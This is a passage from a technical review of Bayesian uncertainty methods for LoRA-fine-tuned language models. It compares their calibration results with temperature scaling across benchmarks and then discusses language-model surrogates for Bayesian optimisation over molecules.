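There is also a reasonable case for treating only the adapter weights as uncertain. An adapter's effect on a logit depends on the whole pretrained network, through the Jacobian. If the network represents a question very differently from the training questions, its gradients may point in directions that the data never constrained, which would make the variance large. In that case, the frozen weights help identify unfamiliar questions even though they carry no uncertainty themselves. And if pretraining has determined those weights as well as Yang and colleagues assume, leaving them fixed loses little.

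This second argument works only if the adapter's variance responds to the data. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied Laplace-LoRA to Phi-2, a small language model, and found that the uncertainty stayed flat as they varied the amount of fine-tuning data. They suggest that pretraining on so much data had left little for fine-tuning to change. But the posterior does not include the pretraining data, and its variance should still shrink as fine-tuning examples accumulate. Another possible explanation is that the checkpoints had almost no curvature, so the prior set the variance regardless of the number of examples.

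Results on unfamiliar inputs are also mixed. Dubovik and colleagues trained RoBERTa cores on CoLA, used SWAG for the posterior, and tried to detect sentences from MRPC and SST-2. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.58 on MRPC and 0.64 on SST-2. The entropy of a core checkpoint without a posterior did better, at 0.70 and 0.84. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues had more success with mutual information from a Laplace posterior, but they used a different prior and different tasks.

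BayesER perturbs the released model directly, and its samples measure how stable a prediction is when the last few layers change slightly. They don't measure uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining, because a posterior over the pretrained weights would have to include the curvature from the pretraining data. If the task prompts supplied 100,000 token positions and pretraining supplied ten trillion similar ones, leaving out the pretraining positions would make the standard deviation 10,000 times too large wherever the data outweigh the prior. Instability can still be a useful warning sign, but a model can also give a stable wrong answer about a fact it never learned.

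## The Bayesian Adaptation Gym and the competing methods

Laplace-LoRA computes its posterior after fine-tuning from the curvature at one checkpoint. Several newer methods learn the spread of the weights during fine-tuning or find it by trial and error, and their developers usually report better calibration than Laplace-LoRA. In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues at SRI International released the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a benchmark that runs most of these methods on the same models and data.

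### How the other methods get a posterior

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses variational inference. It gives every weight in A a mean and a variance and trains both, while B remains an ordinary matrix. Each training step draws one sample of A and adjusts the means and variances to increase

expected log-likelihood − β × KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The KL divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. The first term narrows the posterior wherever noise in the weights harms the predictions, and the second keeps it wide elsewhere. For a single weight with β = 1 and a quadratic loss of curvature h, the best variance is 1/(h + λ), the same as in a Laplace approximation. The methods differ when the loss is not quadratic, because BLoB measures the loss at sampled weights and Laplace extrapolates from the curvature at a single point. BLoB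 needs about 40% more trainable parameters than LoRA.

ScalaBL, from Samplawski and colleagues (2025), also uses variational inference, but over far fewer parameters. It writes the weight update as B diag(s) A, where s is a vector with one entry per rank, and puts a Gaussian over s alone. The vector s is like the diagonal of the small core used by Dubovik and colleagues, except that A and B keep training. On Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL adds 912 parameters to LoRA's 3.8 million, while BLoB adds 1.6 million. This saves little memory in practice because the frozen model takes up most of it. Training used 22.8 gigabytes and took 1,050 seconds with ScalaBL, compared with 23.5 gigabytes and 1,064 seconds with BLoB.

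Training-free Bayesianization (TFB), from Shi and colleagues (2025), starts from a trained adapter, as Laplace-LoRA does, but computes no curvature. It adds Gaussian noise to the adapter matrix A, scaled so that the update BA is equally uncertain in each output direction. A single number sets the amount of noise in every layer, and a binary search finds the largest value that keeps the change in loss on a reference data set small. The search needs repeated forward passes over the data but no gradients, whereas K-FAC needs one pass with gradients.

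*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) borrows from sparse Gaussian processes, which describe a large random object through a few "inducing" variables. (The Laplace-LoRA software has almost the same name but is unrelated.) A random 9 by 9 matrix controls each of A and B, and learned linear maps expand it to full size. A normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation, lets the small matrix have a non-Gaussian distribution. On OpenBookQA, removing the flow raised the NLL from 0.49 to 0.58 but hardly changed the ECE.

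On Winogrande-medium, *Bayesian-LoRA* compares several of these methods with Laplace-LoRA and a deep ensemble, giving each cost as a multiple of ordinary LoRA's:

| Method | Training time | Training memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| BLoB, four samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
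| Deep ensemble of three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Four forward passes should take about four times as long as one, so the prediction times for BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA depend partly on the software. An ensemble needs three times the memory only if its members train at the same time.

The table leaves out memory use at prediction time, where the sampling methods have a clear advantage over Laplace-LoRA. They run their passes one after another, so in the gym they needed no more memory than a plain adapter.

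### Results on Llama 2 from the methods' own inventors

The next table combines the Llama 2 7B results from two papers that compare a new method with Laplace-LoRA. Each cell gives the ECE in percentage points and the NLL.

| Paper | Method | Origin of the figures | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Winogrande-medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalaBL | Plain fine-tuning | Rerun | 28.2 / 2.47 | 28.3 / 2.71 | 12.0 / 0.98 | 22.0 / 1.14 | 13.9 / 0.91 | 4.6 / 0.27 |
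| ScalaBL | Deep ensemble of three | Rerun | 24.6 / 1.47 | 25.1 / 1.93 | 10.0 / 0.74 | 17.0 / 0.73 | 10.8 / 0.64 | 3.1 / 0.25 |
| ScalaBL | Laplace-LoRA | Copied from BLoB's paper | 4.2 / 0.60 | 16.3 / 1.03 | 33.3 / 0.88 | 7.4 / 0.57 | 8.7 / 0.52 | 1.3 / 0.31 |
| ScalaBL | BLoB | Rerun | 5.6 / 0.66 | 14.1 / 0.87 | 3.4 / 0.38 | 3.4 / 0.51 | 2.8 / 0.47 | 1.1 / 0.23 |
| ScalaBL | ScalaBL | Own method | 9.5 / 0.59 | 9.8 / 0.79 | 3.5 / 0.39 | 4.3 / 0.51 | 3.6 / 0.51 | 1.8 / 0.25 |
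| Bayesian-LoRA | Laplace-LoRA | Same as Yang and colleagues' | 7.8 / 0.66 | 7.5 / 0.86 | 3.4 / 0.41 | 4.8 / 0.55 | 3.5 / 0.62 | 1.9 / 0.34 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | BLoB | Probably copied | 9.4 / 0.63 | 9.6 / 0.78 | 3.6 / 0.40 | 3.0 / 0.54 | 3.8 / 0.50 | 1.4 / 0.31 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA | Own method | 4.9 / 0.79 | 9.2 / 0.77 | 5.3 / 0.38 | 3.0 / 0.62 | 5.7 / 0.49 | 2.1 / 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues report an ECE of 33.3 points for Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Easy, while Yang and colleagues report 3.4. Yang and colleagues got 3.4 by tuning the prior on validation questions, but even without validation data they got 5.4. The 33.3 must come from Wang and colleagues' own run of the method. An ECE so far above the 20% error rate means the model was underconfident.

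Samplawski and colleagues (2025) also saw this failure when they reran Yang and colleagues' code on Qwen2.5-7B. Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 37.9 points on ARC-Challenge and 33.8 on ARC-Easy, compared with 10.1 and 4.2 for the plain checkpoint. On OpenBookQA and BoolQ, however, it had the lowest ECE of all seven methods, at 1.9 and 1.2 points.

*Bayesian-LoRA* states that all its methods share the same hyperparameters, but its Laplace-LoRA row matches Yang and colleagues' validation-set results to the last digit. That row almost certainly comes from their runs, which used rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, while Bayesian-LoRA used rank 9 on the query and key matrices. Bayesian-LoRA also trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities and can improve calibration without any posterior. Even so, its ECE is higher than Laplace-LoRA's on four of the six tasks.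 On Winogrande-small, where its ECE is lower, its NLL of 0.79 is worse than the 0.69 from giving both options equal probability. A few extremely confident mistakes could raise NLL this much with little effect on ECE.

The results on unfamiliar questions also contain an inconsistency. *Bayesian-LoRA* reports the lowest ECE in three of four MMLU subjects, including an ECE of 16.5 points on law. For last-layer Laplace on law, it lists an ECE of 33.6 and an NLL of 1.49. Yang and colleagues report the same NLL with an ECE of 15.7, which would give last-layer Laplace the lower ECE of the two methods on law.

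### Standard tasks leave little to learn

Samplawski and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3 vision-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion. They took each method's settings from its original code. Most results are averages over four random seeds, with rank-8 adapters trained for 5,000 steps at a batch size of four. The sampling methods average over ten passes, and the ensembles have ten members. The benchmark is not fully independent, since four of its five authors also wrote the ScalaBL paper.

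Their main charge against earlier comparisons is that fine-tuning barely improves a current model on most of the usual tasks. They compared the 8-billion-parameter models before and after fine-tuning:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Winogrande-small | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Circuit Logic | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.01 | 0.29 |
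| SLAKE | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.75 | 4.76 |

In Circuit Logic, the model must determine whether a Boolean circuit drawn in text characters outputs true or false. SLAKE has yes/no questions about medical scans. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the model must choose which of four formulas produced a plotted curve. MathVerse has math problems with diagrams.

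Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 0.6 points, though the detailed results list a fine-tuned accuracy of 0.912, which would mean no gain. The researchers found similarly little room for improvement on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. On these datasets, a Bayesian method can do little more than recalibrate what the model already knew, and it uses much more compute than temperature scaling. This criticism applies less to Winogrande, where the model started at chance accuracy.

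The gain on Circuit Logic is smaller than it looks. The task has only two answers, so the original model's accuracy of 0.387 is worse than guessing. In a later test on the same task, several fine-tuned models scored exactly 0.613, which is 1 − 0.387, with no variation between seeds. The likely explanation is that 61.3% of the questions have the same answer and the original model always gave the other one. Measured from 0.613, the gain is 23 points instead of 45, which is still far more than the gain on ARC-Challenge.

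### Laplace-LoRA against temperature scaling

The results for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, again as ECE and NLL, include both old and new tasks:

| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Circuit Logic | SLAKE | SymbolicRegressionQA | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checkpoint | 7.9 / 0.83 | 5.6 / 0.35 | 2.7 / 0.29 | 10.0 / 0.98 | 1.6 / 0.09 | 43.9 / 4.76 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 / 0.28 | 3.3 / 0.22 | 1.8 / 0.29 | 3.2 / 0.27 | 1.4 / 0.09 | 9.7 / 1.14 |
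| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9 / 0.85 | 7.1 / 0.25 | 5.5 / 0.32 | 10.9 / 0.32 | 1.5 / 0.09 | 6.9 / 1.11 |
| BLoB | 3.0 / 0.26 | 3.3 / 0.22 | 3.2 / 0.31 | 4.9 / 0.28 | 1.1 / 0.10 | 17.1 / 1.22 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 / 0.26 | 2.6 / 0.21 | 5.8 / 0.36 | 3.7 / 0.27 | 2.6 / 0.14 | 15.3 / 1.07 |
| TFB | 6.5 / 0.58 | 4.1 / 0.27 | 7.6 / 0.37 | 8.1 / 0.58 | 1.8 / 0.09 | 36.4 / 3.18 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.5 / 0.64 | 5.7 / 0.29 | 3.4 / 0.31 | 8.2 / 0.72 | 1.4 / 0.13 | 22.2 / 1.85 |

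Temperature scaling's NLL is never more than 0.07 above the best in the table. Samplawski and colleagues (2026) make this point about the old tasks, but it holds equally for the new ones. The plain checkpoint is already well calibrated on Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA, which have the most room for learning and 10,000 training examples each. Laplace-LoRA makes calibration slightly worse on Circuit Logic. More room for learning did not by itself reveal an advantage for Bayesian methods.

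TFB's weak correction probably comes from its search rule, which in the gym allows the training loss to change by only 0.3%. On a two-choice question that the model answers correctly and confidently, noise of variance v in the logit multiplies the loss by about e^(v/2). A 0.3% rise corresponds to v = 0.006, which is far too little to correct an overconfident model.

Laplace-LoRA's worst failure is on the ARC tasks, and it grows with the model. These are the ARC-Challenge results:

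| Parameters | Plain checkpoint | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36.3 / 3.96 | 8.4 / 1.06 | 5.7 / 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 20.0 / 1.97 | 6.4 / 0.66 | 18.3 / 0.74 |
| 4 billion | 10.0 / 1.00 | 2.6 / 0.37 | 31.9 / 0.72 |
| 8 billion | 7.9 / 0.83 | 2.8 / 0.28 | 42.9 / 0.85 |
| 14 billion | 5.7 / 0.54 | 1.9 / 0.22 | 45.7 / 0.85 |

The largest model answered 90% of the questions correctly with Laplace-LoRA, down from 93.5%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 44%. On ARC-Easy, ECE also rose from 5.0 points for the smallest model to 40.8 for the largest.

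This looks like the failure that Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found when they chose λ by marginal likelihood. Larger models probably become certain of their training answers sooner, which would explain why they fare worse. The amount of training also fits this explanation, since the models made more passes through both ARC sets than through OpenBookQA, where Laplace-LoRA's ECE stayed between 4.9 and 15.2 points at every model size. The explanation is still a guess without the fitted values of λ.

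Across all five model sizes on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, temperature scaling had a lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA in 13 of 15 cases. BLoB had a lower NLL than temperature scaling in ten cases and tied in one, but it had a higher NLL on all three datasets at 14 billion parameters.

### The effect of training-set size

Winogrande comes in nested training sets of different sizes with a shared test set. Samplawski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on four of them:

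| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checkpoint | 26.4 / 3.03 | 22.7 / 2.61 | 17.0 / 1.42 | 5.3 / 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 13.2 / 0.64 | 12.6 / 0.58 | 10.3 / 0.52 | 5.8 / 0.37 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 17.7 / 0.65 | 18.9 / 0.61 | 9.9 / 0.47 | 2.3 / 0.34 |
| BLoB | 12.6 / 0.72 | 10.8 / 0.61 | 6.6 / 0.44 | 3.5 / 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 15.2 / 0.80 | 12.5 / 0.65 | 4.1 / 0.44 | 2.3 / 0.39 |
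| TFB | 23.1 / 2.06 | 19.9 / 1.87 | 14.0 / 0.99 | 4.1 / 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 25.2 / 2.54 | 19.8 / 1.80 | 11.9 / 0.74 | 5.2 / 0.36 |

They conclude that Bayesian methods help most when training data are scarce, because all the methods converge as the data grow. The improvement over the plain checkpoint does follow that pattern. But giving every answer of the plain model the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would yield an NLL of 0.60, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.41 at the four training-set sizes. No method achieves a lower NLL than that with 160 or 640 examples. Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL do with 2,558, so only then does their confidence help much in telling right answers from wrong ones.

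The comparison with temperature scaling is unfair in both directions. Temperature scaling benefits from a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, almost 200 times as many as the smallest training set, and anyone with that many labels would train on most of them. But it is also at a disadvantage, because the fitted temperature seems to be wrong. With 10,234 training examples, temperature scaling made both the ECE and the NLL worse than the plain checkpoint's at all five model sizes. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so a temperature fitted to 30,000 similar questions should not make the results worse. The validation questions come from the part of Winogrande that appears only in its largest training set, and they may be easier than the test questions.

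This makes Winogrande the gym's best evidence against temperature scaling, though perhaps by accident. With 10,234 examples, Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling at every model size, and it didn't need a validation set that matched the test set. The ARC results are better evidence for temperature scaling, because it clearly beat Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Challenge with only 299 validation questions.

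*Bayesian-LoRA* also reports that temperature scaling worsened the validation NLL on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 1.76 to 1.78. This casts some doubt on the paper's most favourable comparison for Laplace-LoRA, on written-out solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-14B. The NLL there was 2.17 for the plain model, 1.96 with temperature scaling, 0.81 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.51 with Bayesian-LoRA.

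### Unfamiliar questions and changed formats

*Bayesian-LoRA* argues that post-hoc calibration is a fixed rescaling that becomes unreliable when the test questions differ greatly from those used to fit it. The criticism applies to temperature scaling but not to Laplace-LoRA, whose correction depends on the input.

Samplawski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on MMLU subjects, using a version of MMLU with corrected errors. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE and NLL were:

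| Subject | Plain checkpoint | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11.6 / 0.56 | 8.2 / 0.39 | 11.9 / 0.41 | 5.0 / 0.34 | 7.8 / 0.30 |
| Computer science | 22.4 / 1.23 | 13.1 / 0.76 | 9.8 / 0.84 | 16.6 / 0.95 | 14.5 / 0.86 |
| Chemistry | 18.2 / 1.06 | 11.6 / 0.71 | 9.8 / 0.78 | 13.9 / 0.85 | 11.2 / 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 25.6 / 1.64 | 13.4 / 1.03 | 13.6 / 1.04 | 16.8 / 1.12 | 15.3 / 1.05 |
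| Physics | 31.0 / 1.69 | 16.9 / 0.97 | 12.1 / 0.99 | 22.3 / 1.22 | 21.9 / 1.04 |

Laplace-LoRA has the lowest ECE in three subjects. Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL in four, and its NLL is lower than Laplace-LoRA's in all 25 combinations of subject and model size. Each subject has only about 100 questions and the comparisons reuse the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than 25 separate tests. Still, a correction that adapted well to unfamiliar questions should have had a lower NLL than temperature scaling in some of the comparisons.

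Circuit Logic allows a different kind of shift, because the same problem can appear as a drawn circuit or as a logical formula. When models of four sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, were trained on circuits and tested on formulas, Laplace-LoRA had a higher NLL than the plain checkpoint at every size (0.47 against 0.43 for the largest). A likely reason is that the plain model was already underconfident on the formulas. With two answer choices, averaging over a posterior can only reduce confidence, while a temperature below 1 can increase it.

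In the opposite direction, accuracy fell from 84% to about 65% for the largest plain model. BLoB kept 74% accuracy and had an NLL of 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the plain checkpoint, 0.63 for temperature scaling and 0.64 for Laplace-LoRA.

The researchers also added random noise to the medical scans in SLAKE. At the highest noise level, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB all had much higher average entropy on the questions they got wrong than the plain model did. Temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on wrong answers does not by itself show that a model can recognise its mistakes, because raising the temperature also increases the entropy of right answers.

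### Ranking questions by what the model has yet to learn

All these results favour temperature scaling, but it applies the same temperature to every question, so it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged on questions with two answer choices. If the least certain tenth of those answers went to a human reviewer, the reviewer would get the same ones before and after scaling. A posterior can change that selection, and its mutual information can separate questions that more training would help with from those that are ambiguous.

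ECE does not measure how well a posterior ranks questions, and NLL mixes this ranking with the overall level of confidence. A posterior with a badly chosen λ might rank questions well and still have a poor NLL. Fitting a temperature on top of each posterior and comparing the result with the temperature-scaled checkpoint could show whether this happens, but the gym does not include this comparison.

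The Bayesian Adaptation Gym includes active learning, in which the model chooses its own training questions. Samplawski and colleagues (2026) began with ten random questions from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round, they trained a new adapter on the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, scored 1,000 unlabelled questions, and added the ten highest-scoring ones, with their labels, to the training set. They scored questions by mutual information for the Bayesian methods and by the entropy of the predictions for the plain and temperature-scaled models.

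Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the non-Bayesian ones. ScalaBL did best, and deep ensembles and TFB also did well. BLoB did only about as well as dropout, although it had been among the best on the standard tasks. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly because it had so few training examples. They suggest that ScalaBL's small number of uncertain weights acted as useful regularisation.

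Regularisation could also explain part of the Bayesian advantage. A method that makes better-calibrated predictions from 50 examples will have a lower NLL even if it chose those examples badly. To isolate the value of the ranking, one would have to compare each method with a version of itself that picks questions at random.

The evidence for Laplace-LoRA's own rankings therefore comes mainly from Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' tests with inputs from a different task, where whether mutual information worked depended on the choice of λ. Temperature scaling also has a practical problem in active learning, because it needs labels of its own. The validation set for SymbolicRegressionQA has 1,000 labelled questions, and anyone who had that many labels would have little reason to start training with ten.

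## Bayesian optimisation over molecules

Chemists can list far more molecules than they can make and test. Bayesian optimisation is a way of choosing which one to test next when each test is expensive. It resembles the active learning in the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, but the aim is to find a very good molecule rather than predict well for all of them. A Laplace approximation can supply the uncertainty estimates that Bayesian optimisation needs, and several groups have tried this with language models that take molecules as text input.

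### Choosing the next test

The surrogate stands in for the expensive test and predicts its result with a mean and a standard deviation. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to the molecules tested so far.
2. Score every untested candidate with an acquisition rule.
3. Test the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the training data and repeat until the budget runs out.

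A candidate can deserve a test because its predicted value is high or because the surrogate knows little about it, and acquisition rules weigh these two reasons differently. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and standard deviation s, and a best result b, it equals

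(m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − b)/s

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Thompson sampling instead draws one function at random from the posterior and picks the candidate with the highest value under that function. A third rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a fixed multiple of s to m.

Suppose the best result so far is 5. Candidate A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it will almost certainly land close to the current best. Candidate B has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1. It will probably be worse than A, but it could be much better. The table shows how the choice depends on B's standard deviation:

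| Standard deviation of B | Expected improvement, A | Expected improvement, B | Chance that Thompson sampling picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.198 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | under 0.0001 | 0.02% |

With a standard deviation of 1, B's expected improvement is five times A's. At 0.5 the two are almost tied, and at 0.1 neither rule would realistically select B. The predicted means are the same in every row, so a surrogate with accurate predictions but poor variances can still lead to bad choices.

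The scale of the uncertainty matters too. If the surrogate's standard deviations for both candidates were 30% of the correct values, the expected improvements would be 0.012 for A and 0.006 for B, and the choice would change from B to A even though B would still be ten times as uncertain as A. In a Laplace approximation, that scale depends heavily on λ.

### Laplace surrogates before language models

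The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated, so testing one molecule also informs predictions for similar ones. The linearised Laplace approximation is also a Gaussian process. Its mean is the trained network's prediction, and the covariance between predictions for molecules x and x′ is J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ.

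These surrogates predict a number instead of a class. With a squared-error loss, the second derivative with respect to the prediction is 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. For a fixed σ², this stays the same however well the model fits, so the curvature does not vanish at an overfitted checkpoint, as it can with a fine-tuned classifier. But estimating σ² from the training errors of a network that has memorised its data gives too small a value, which makes the curvature too large and the posterior too narrow.

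In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) tried the approach with small networks on three problems. Two were standard test functions of two variables, and the third was to find a 784-pixel image as close as possible to a hidden handwritten digit. The searches began from 20 random points and used expected improvement. The Laplace surrogates matched or beat a Gaussian process with a standard kernel on all three problems. On the image problem, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while the Laplace surrogates came close to the digit within a few steps.

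They attribute this success to the networks' more accurate predictions, which would mean it came more from the predicted means than from the variances. One of their other experiments gives a reason to doubt the variances. Thompson sampling draws a whole function, so it needs good joint predictions, in which the values for two similar inputs rise and fall together. On seven artificial classification problems, Kristiadi and colleagues (2023) measured the divergence between the predicted distribution and the true one, on a scale where uniform guessing scores 1. A plain network scored 0.39 and an ensemble 0.38. A Kronecker-factored posterior over all the weights, with λ fitted during training, scored 0.57, and a last-layer posterior with λ fitted afterwards scored 0.64. Accuracy was between 91% and 92% for all four. They had expected Laplace to do at least as well as the plain network and could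 not explain why it didn't.

The pitfall in their title concerns inputs far from the data. A network with ReLU activations, the most common kind, is linear there, so its prediction keeps rising or falling without limit in a given direction. If the prediction grows as 2x and its standard deviation as 0.5x, an upper confidence bound of one standard deviation grows as 2.5x, and the search keeps moving to larger x. Setting bounds on x and starting from random points inside them reduces the problem. A search over a fixed list of molecules is already bounded, although the surrogate may still favour the most unusual molecules on the list.

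### Two ways to use a language model as the surrogate

In *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, Kristiadi and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models improve this kind of search. They used eight problems, two of which combine a pair of goals:

| Problem | Goal | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Redoxmer | Lowest redox potential, for flow batteries | 1,407 |
| Solvation | Lowest solvation energy, for flow batteries | the same 1,407 |
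| Kinase | Lowest docking score, for drug discovery | 10,449 |
| Laser | Highest fluorescence oscillator strength | 10,000 |
| Photovoltaics | Highest power conversion efficiency | 10,000 |
| Photoswitches | Longest wavelength of one electronic transition | 392 |
| Multi-redox | Redox potential and solvation energy together | 1,407 |
| Multi-laser | Oscillator strength and electronic gap together | 10,000 |

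In the first design, the language model stays frozen. Each molecule is given to it as a SMILES string, a text notation in which sulfuric acid is OS(=O)(=O)O, and the average of the model's final-layer activations serves as the molecule's features. A separate surrogate learns to predict the property from these features, using either a Gaussian process or a small neural network with hidden layers of 50 units and a Laplace approximation. The choice of network follows *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023). The Laplace approximation uses Kronecker-factored curvature, except with Llama 2 features, for which a diagonal approximation performed better.

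In the second design, the language model is the surrogate. A new output layer turns its final activations into a single number. In each round, Kristiadi and colleagues (2024) trained this layer together with fresh rank-4 LoRA adapters, which in most models were on the key and value matrices. They then placed a linearised Laplace posterior over all of these weights, as in Laplace-LoRA. The curvature was always Kronecker-factored, and each layer had its own λ, fitted by marginal likelihood after training. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they trained with weight decay, so their checkpoints should be somewhat closer to a MAP estimate.

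K-FAC was a convenience here and not a necessity. A search that starts from 10 molecules and runs for 100 rounds never has more than 110 training examples, and with a single output each example constrains one direction in weight space. The exact linearised posterior, with every correlation between layers, then needs only a 110 by 110 matrix. If K holds the prior covariances between the tested molecules and k those between a new molecule and the tested ones, the variance for the new molecule is

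prior variance − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

This is the ordinary Gaussian-process formula applied to the network's Jacobians, and it would have avoided K-FAC's approximation errors.

### What the language models added

With frozen features, the general-purpose models (T5, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B) tended to do worse than Morgan fingerprints, a decades-old method of encoding which small groups of atoms a molecule contains. The two models trained on chemistry, T5-Chem (a version of T5 further trained on chemical tasks) and MolFormer (a transformer trained only on molecules), generally did better than both. MolFormer did slightly better than T5-Chem on average, although it has 44 million parameters and T5-Chem has 220 million. MolFormer was trained on about three times as many molecules, and Kristiadi and colleagues (2024) suspect that this mattered more than any ability with natural language. On the two problems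 with two goals each, T5-Chem did best overall.

Wording the input as a question or an unfinished sentence did not fix the general models' poor performance. T5-Chem worked best with the bare SMILES string, the format of its training data.

Fine-tuning improved both T5 and T5-Chem on most problems, but it made little difference on a few and made T5-Chem worse on photovoltaics. The researchers attribute these weaker results to using the same learning rate, weight decay and other settings in almost every case. Using the same settings is a fair test of how the method would behave in practice, because a chemist with ten measurements cannot tune them.

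They also compared the frozen design with BO-LIFT, which needs no separate surrogate model. BO-LIFT prompts a chat model with five tested molecules and their values, samples five predictions for a new molecule, and uses their mean and variance. With so few samples, the standard deviation is itself uncertain by roughly a third. On 200 redoxmer candidates over 15 rounds, the method failed with Llama 2. It did much better with GPT-4, but still worse than T5-Chem features with a Bayesian surrogate. One run cost between $12 and $18, and five runs on the full redoxmer problem would have cost about $20,000. Chat models have since become far cheaper and more capable, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

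Scoring the candidates took the most time in the fine-tuned design. Every round changes the adapters, so every remaining molecule needs a new forward pass, plus a backward pass for its Jacobian. With 10,000 candidates and 100 rounds, that makes about a million of each to guide 100 tests. Time per round grew almost in proportion to the number of candidates, while training on the few tested molecules took comparatively little time. The frozen design avoids this repeated work by computing the features once and storing them, and its search loop ran on a laptop.

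In these searches, "testing" a molecule meant looking up a value that physics simulations had already produced for every candidate. Researchers could measure the method's performance because they knew the best candidate in advance, but this setup leaves out measurement noise, failed syntheses and the possibility that the simulation is wrong about the real molecule.

The experiments also do not show how much the uncertainty contributed. Fine-tuning changes the features, predictions and variances together, and any of these changes could improve the search. The missing control is a greedy search that uses the same fine-tuned model and always tests the candidate with the highest predicted value. Two of the comparisons give partial evidence. Laplace networks were generally better surrogates than Gaussian processes on the same features, but the two differ in their predictions as well as their variances.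 Replacing Thompson sampling with expected improvement made no significant difference on average, which suggests that the search did not depend much on exactly how it used the variances. On individual problems, however, the difference could be significant in either direction.

### Training the Gaussian process and the language model together

*GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) replaces the Laplace approximation with a Gaussian process. The method is a form of deep kernel learning, which *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* describes as putting a Gaussian process on top of a neural network that extracts features. Here the network is a language model with rank-4 LoRA adapters, followed by a small projection layer. The adapter weights have no posterior, so all the uncertainty comes from the Gaussian process.

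The adapters and the kernel settings train together by maximising the marginal likelihood, which a Gaussian process gives exactly:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

Here y is the vector of n measured values and K is their covariance matrix, including noise. Maximising this expression pulls molecules with similar results together in feature space. Suppose two molecules each have a prior variance of 1 and a measured value of 1. Leaving out the constant, the expression equals −1 if the kernel treats them as unrelated and −0.52 if it gives them a correlation of 0.5. If the measured values are 1 and −1, the same correlation lowers the result from −1 to −1.86, so training pushes those molecules apart.

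The Laplace surrogate learns its features from squared error alone and adds the uncertainty later. Ranković and Schwaller argue that this separation is harmful. They compared the methods on 19 problems: 11 on choosing reaction conditions, three on other laboratory processes, and five from Kristiadi and colleagues (2024). Each search started from ten poor candidates and ran for 50 rounds with expected improvement. They scored each search by the share of the best 5% of candidates it found.

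On five sets of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, a common way to join carbon to nitrogen, the average shares were:

| Surrogate | Share of the top 5% found |
|---|---|
| Random search | 6.2% |
| Gaussian process, frozen Llama 3 8B | 18.1% |
| Gaussian process, frozen T5 | 24.5% |
| Gaussian process, frozen OpenAI embeddings | 25.7% |
| Gaussian process, reaction fingerprints | 37.8% |
| Gaussian process, frozen T5 with a trained projection layer | 41.1% |
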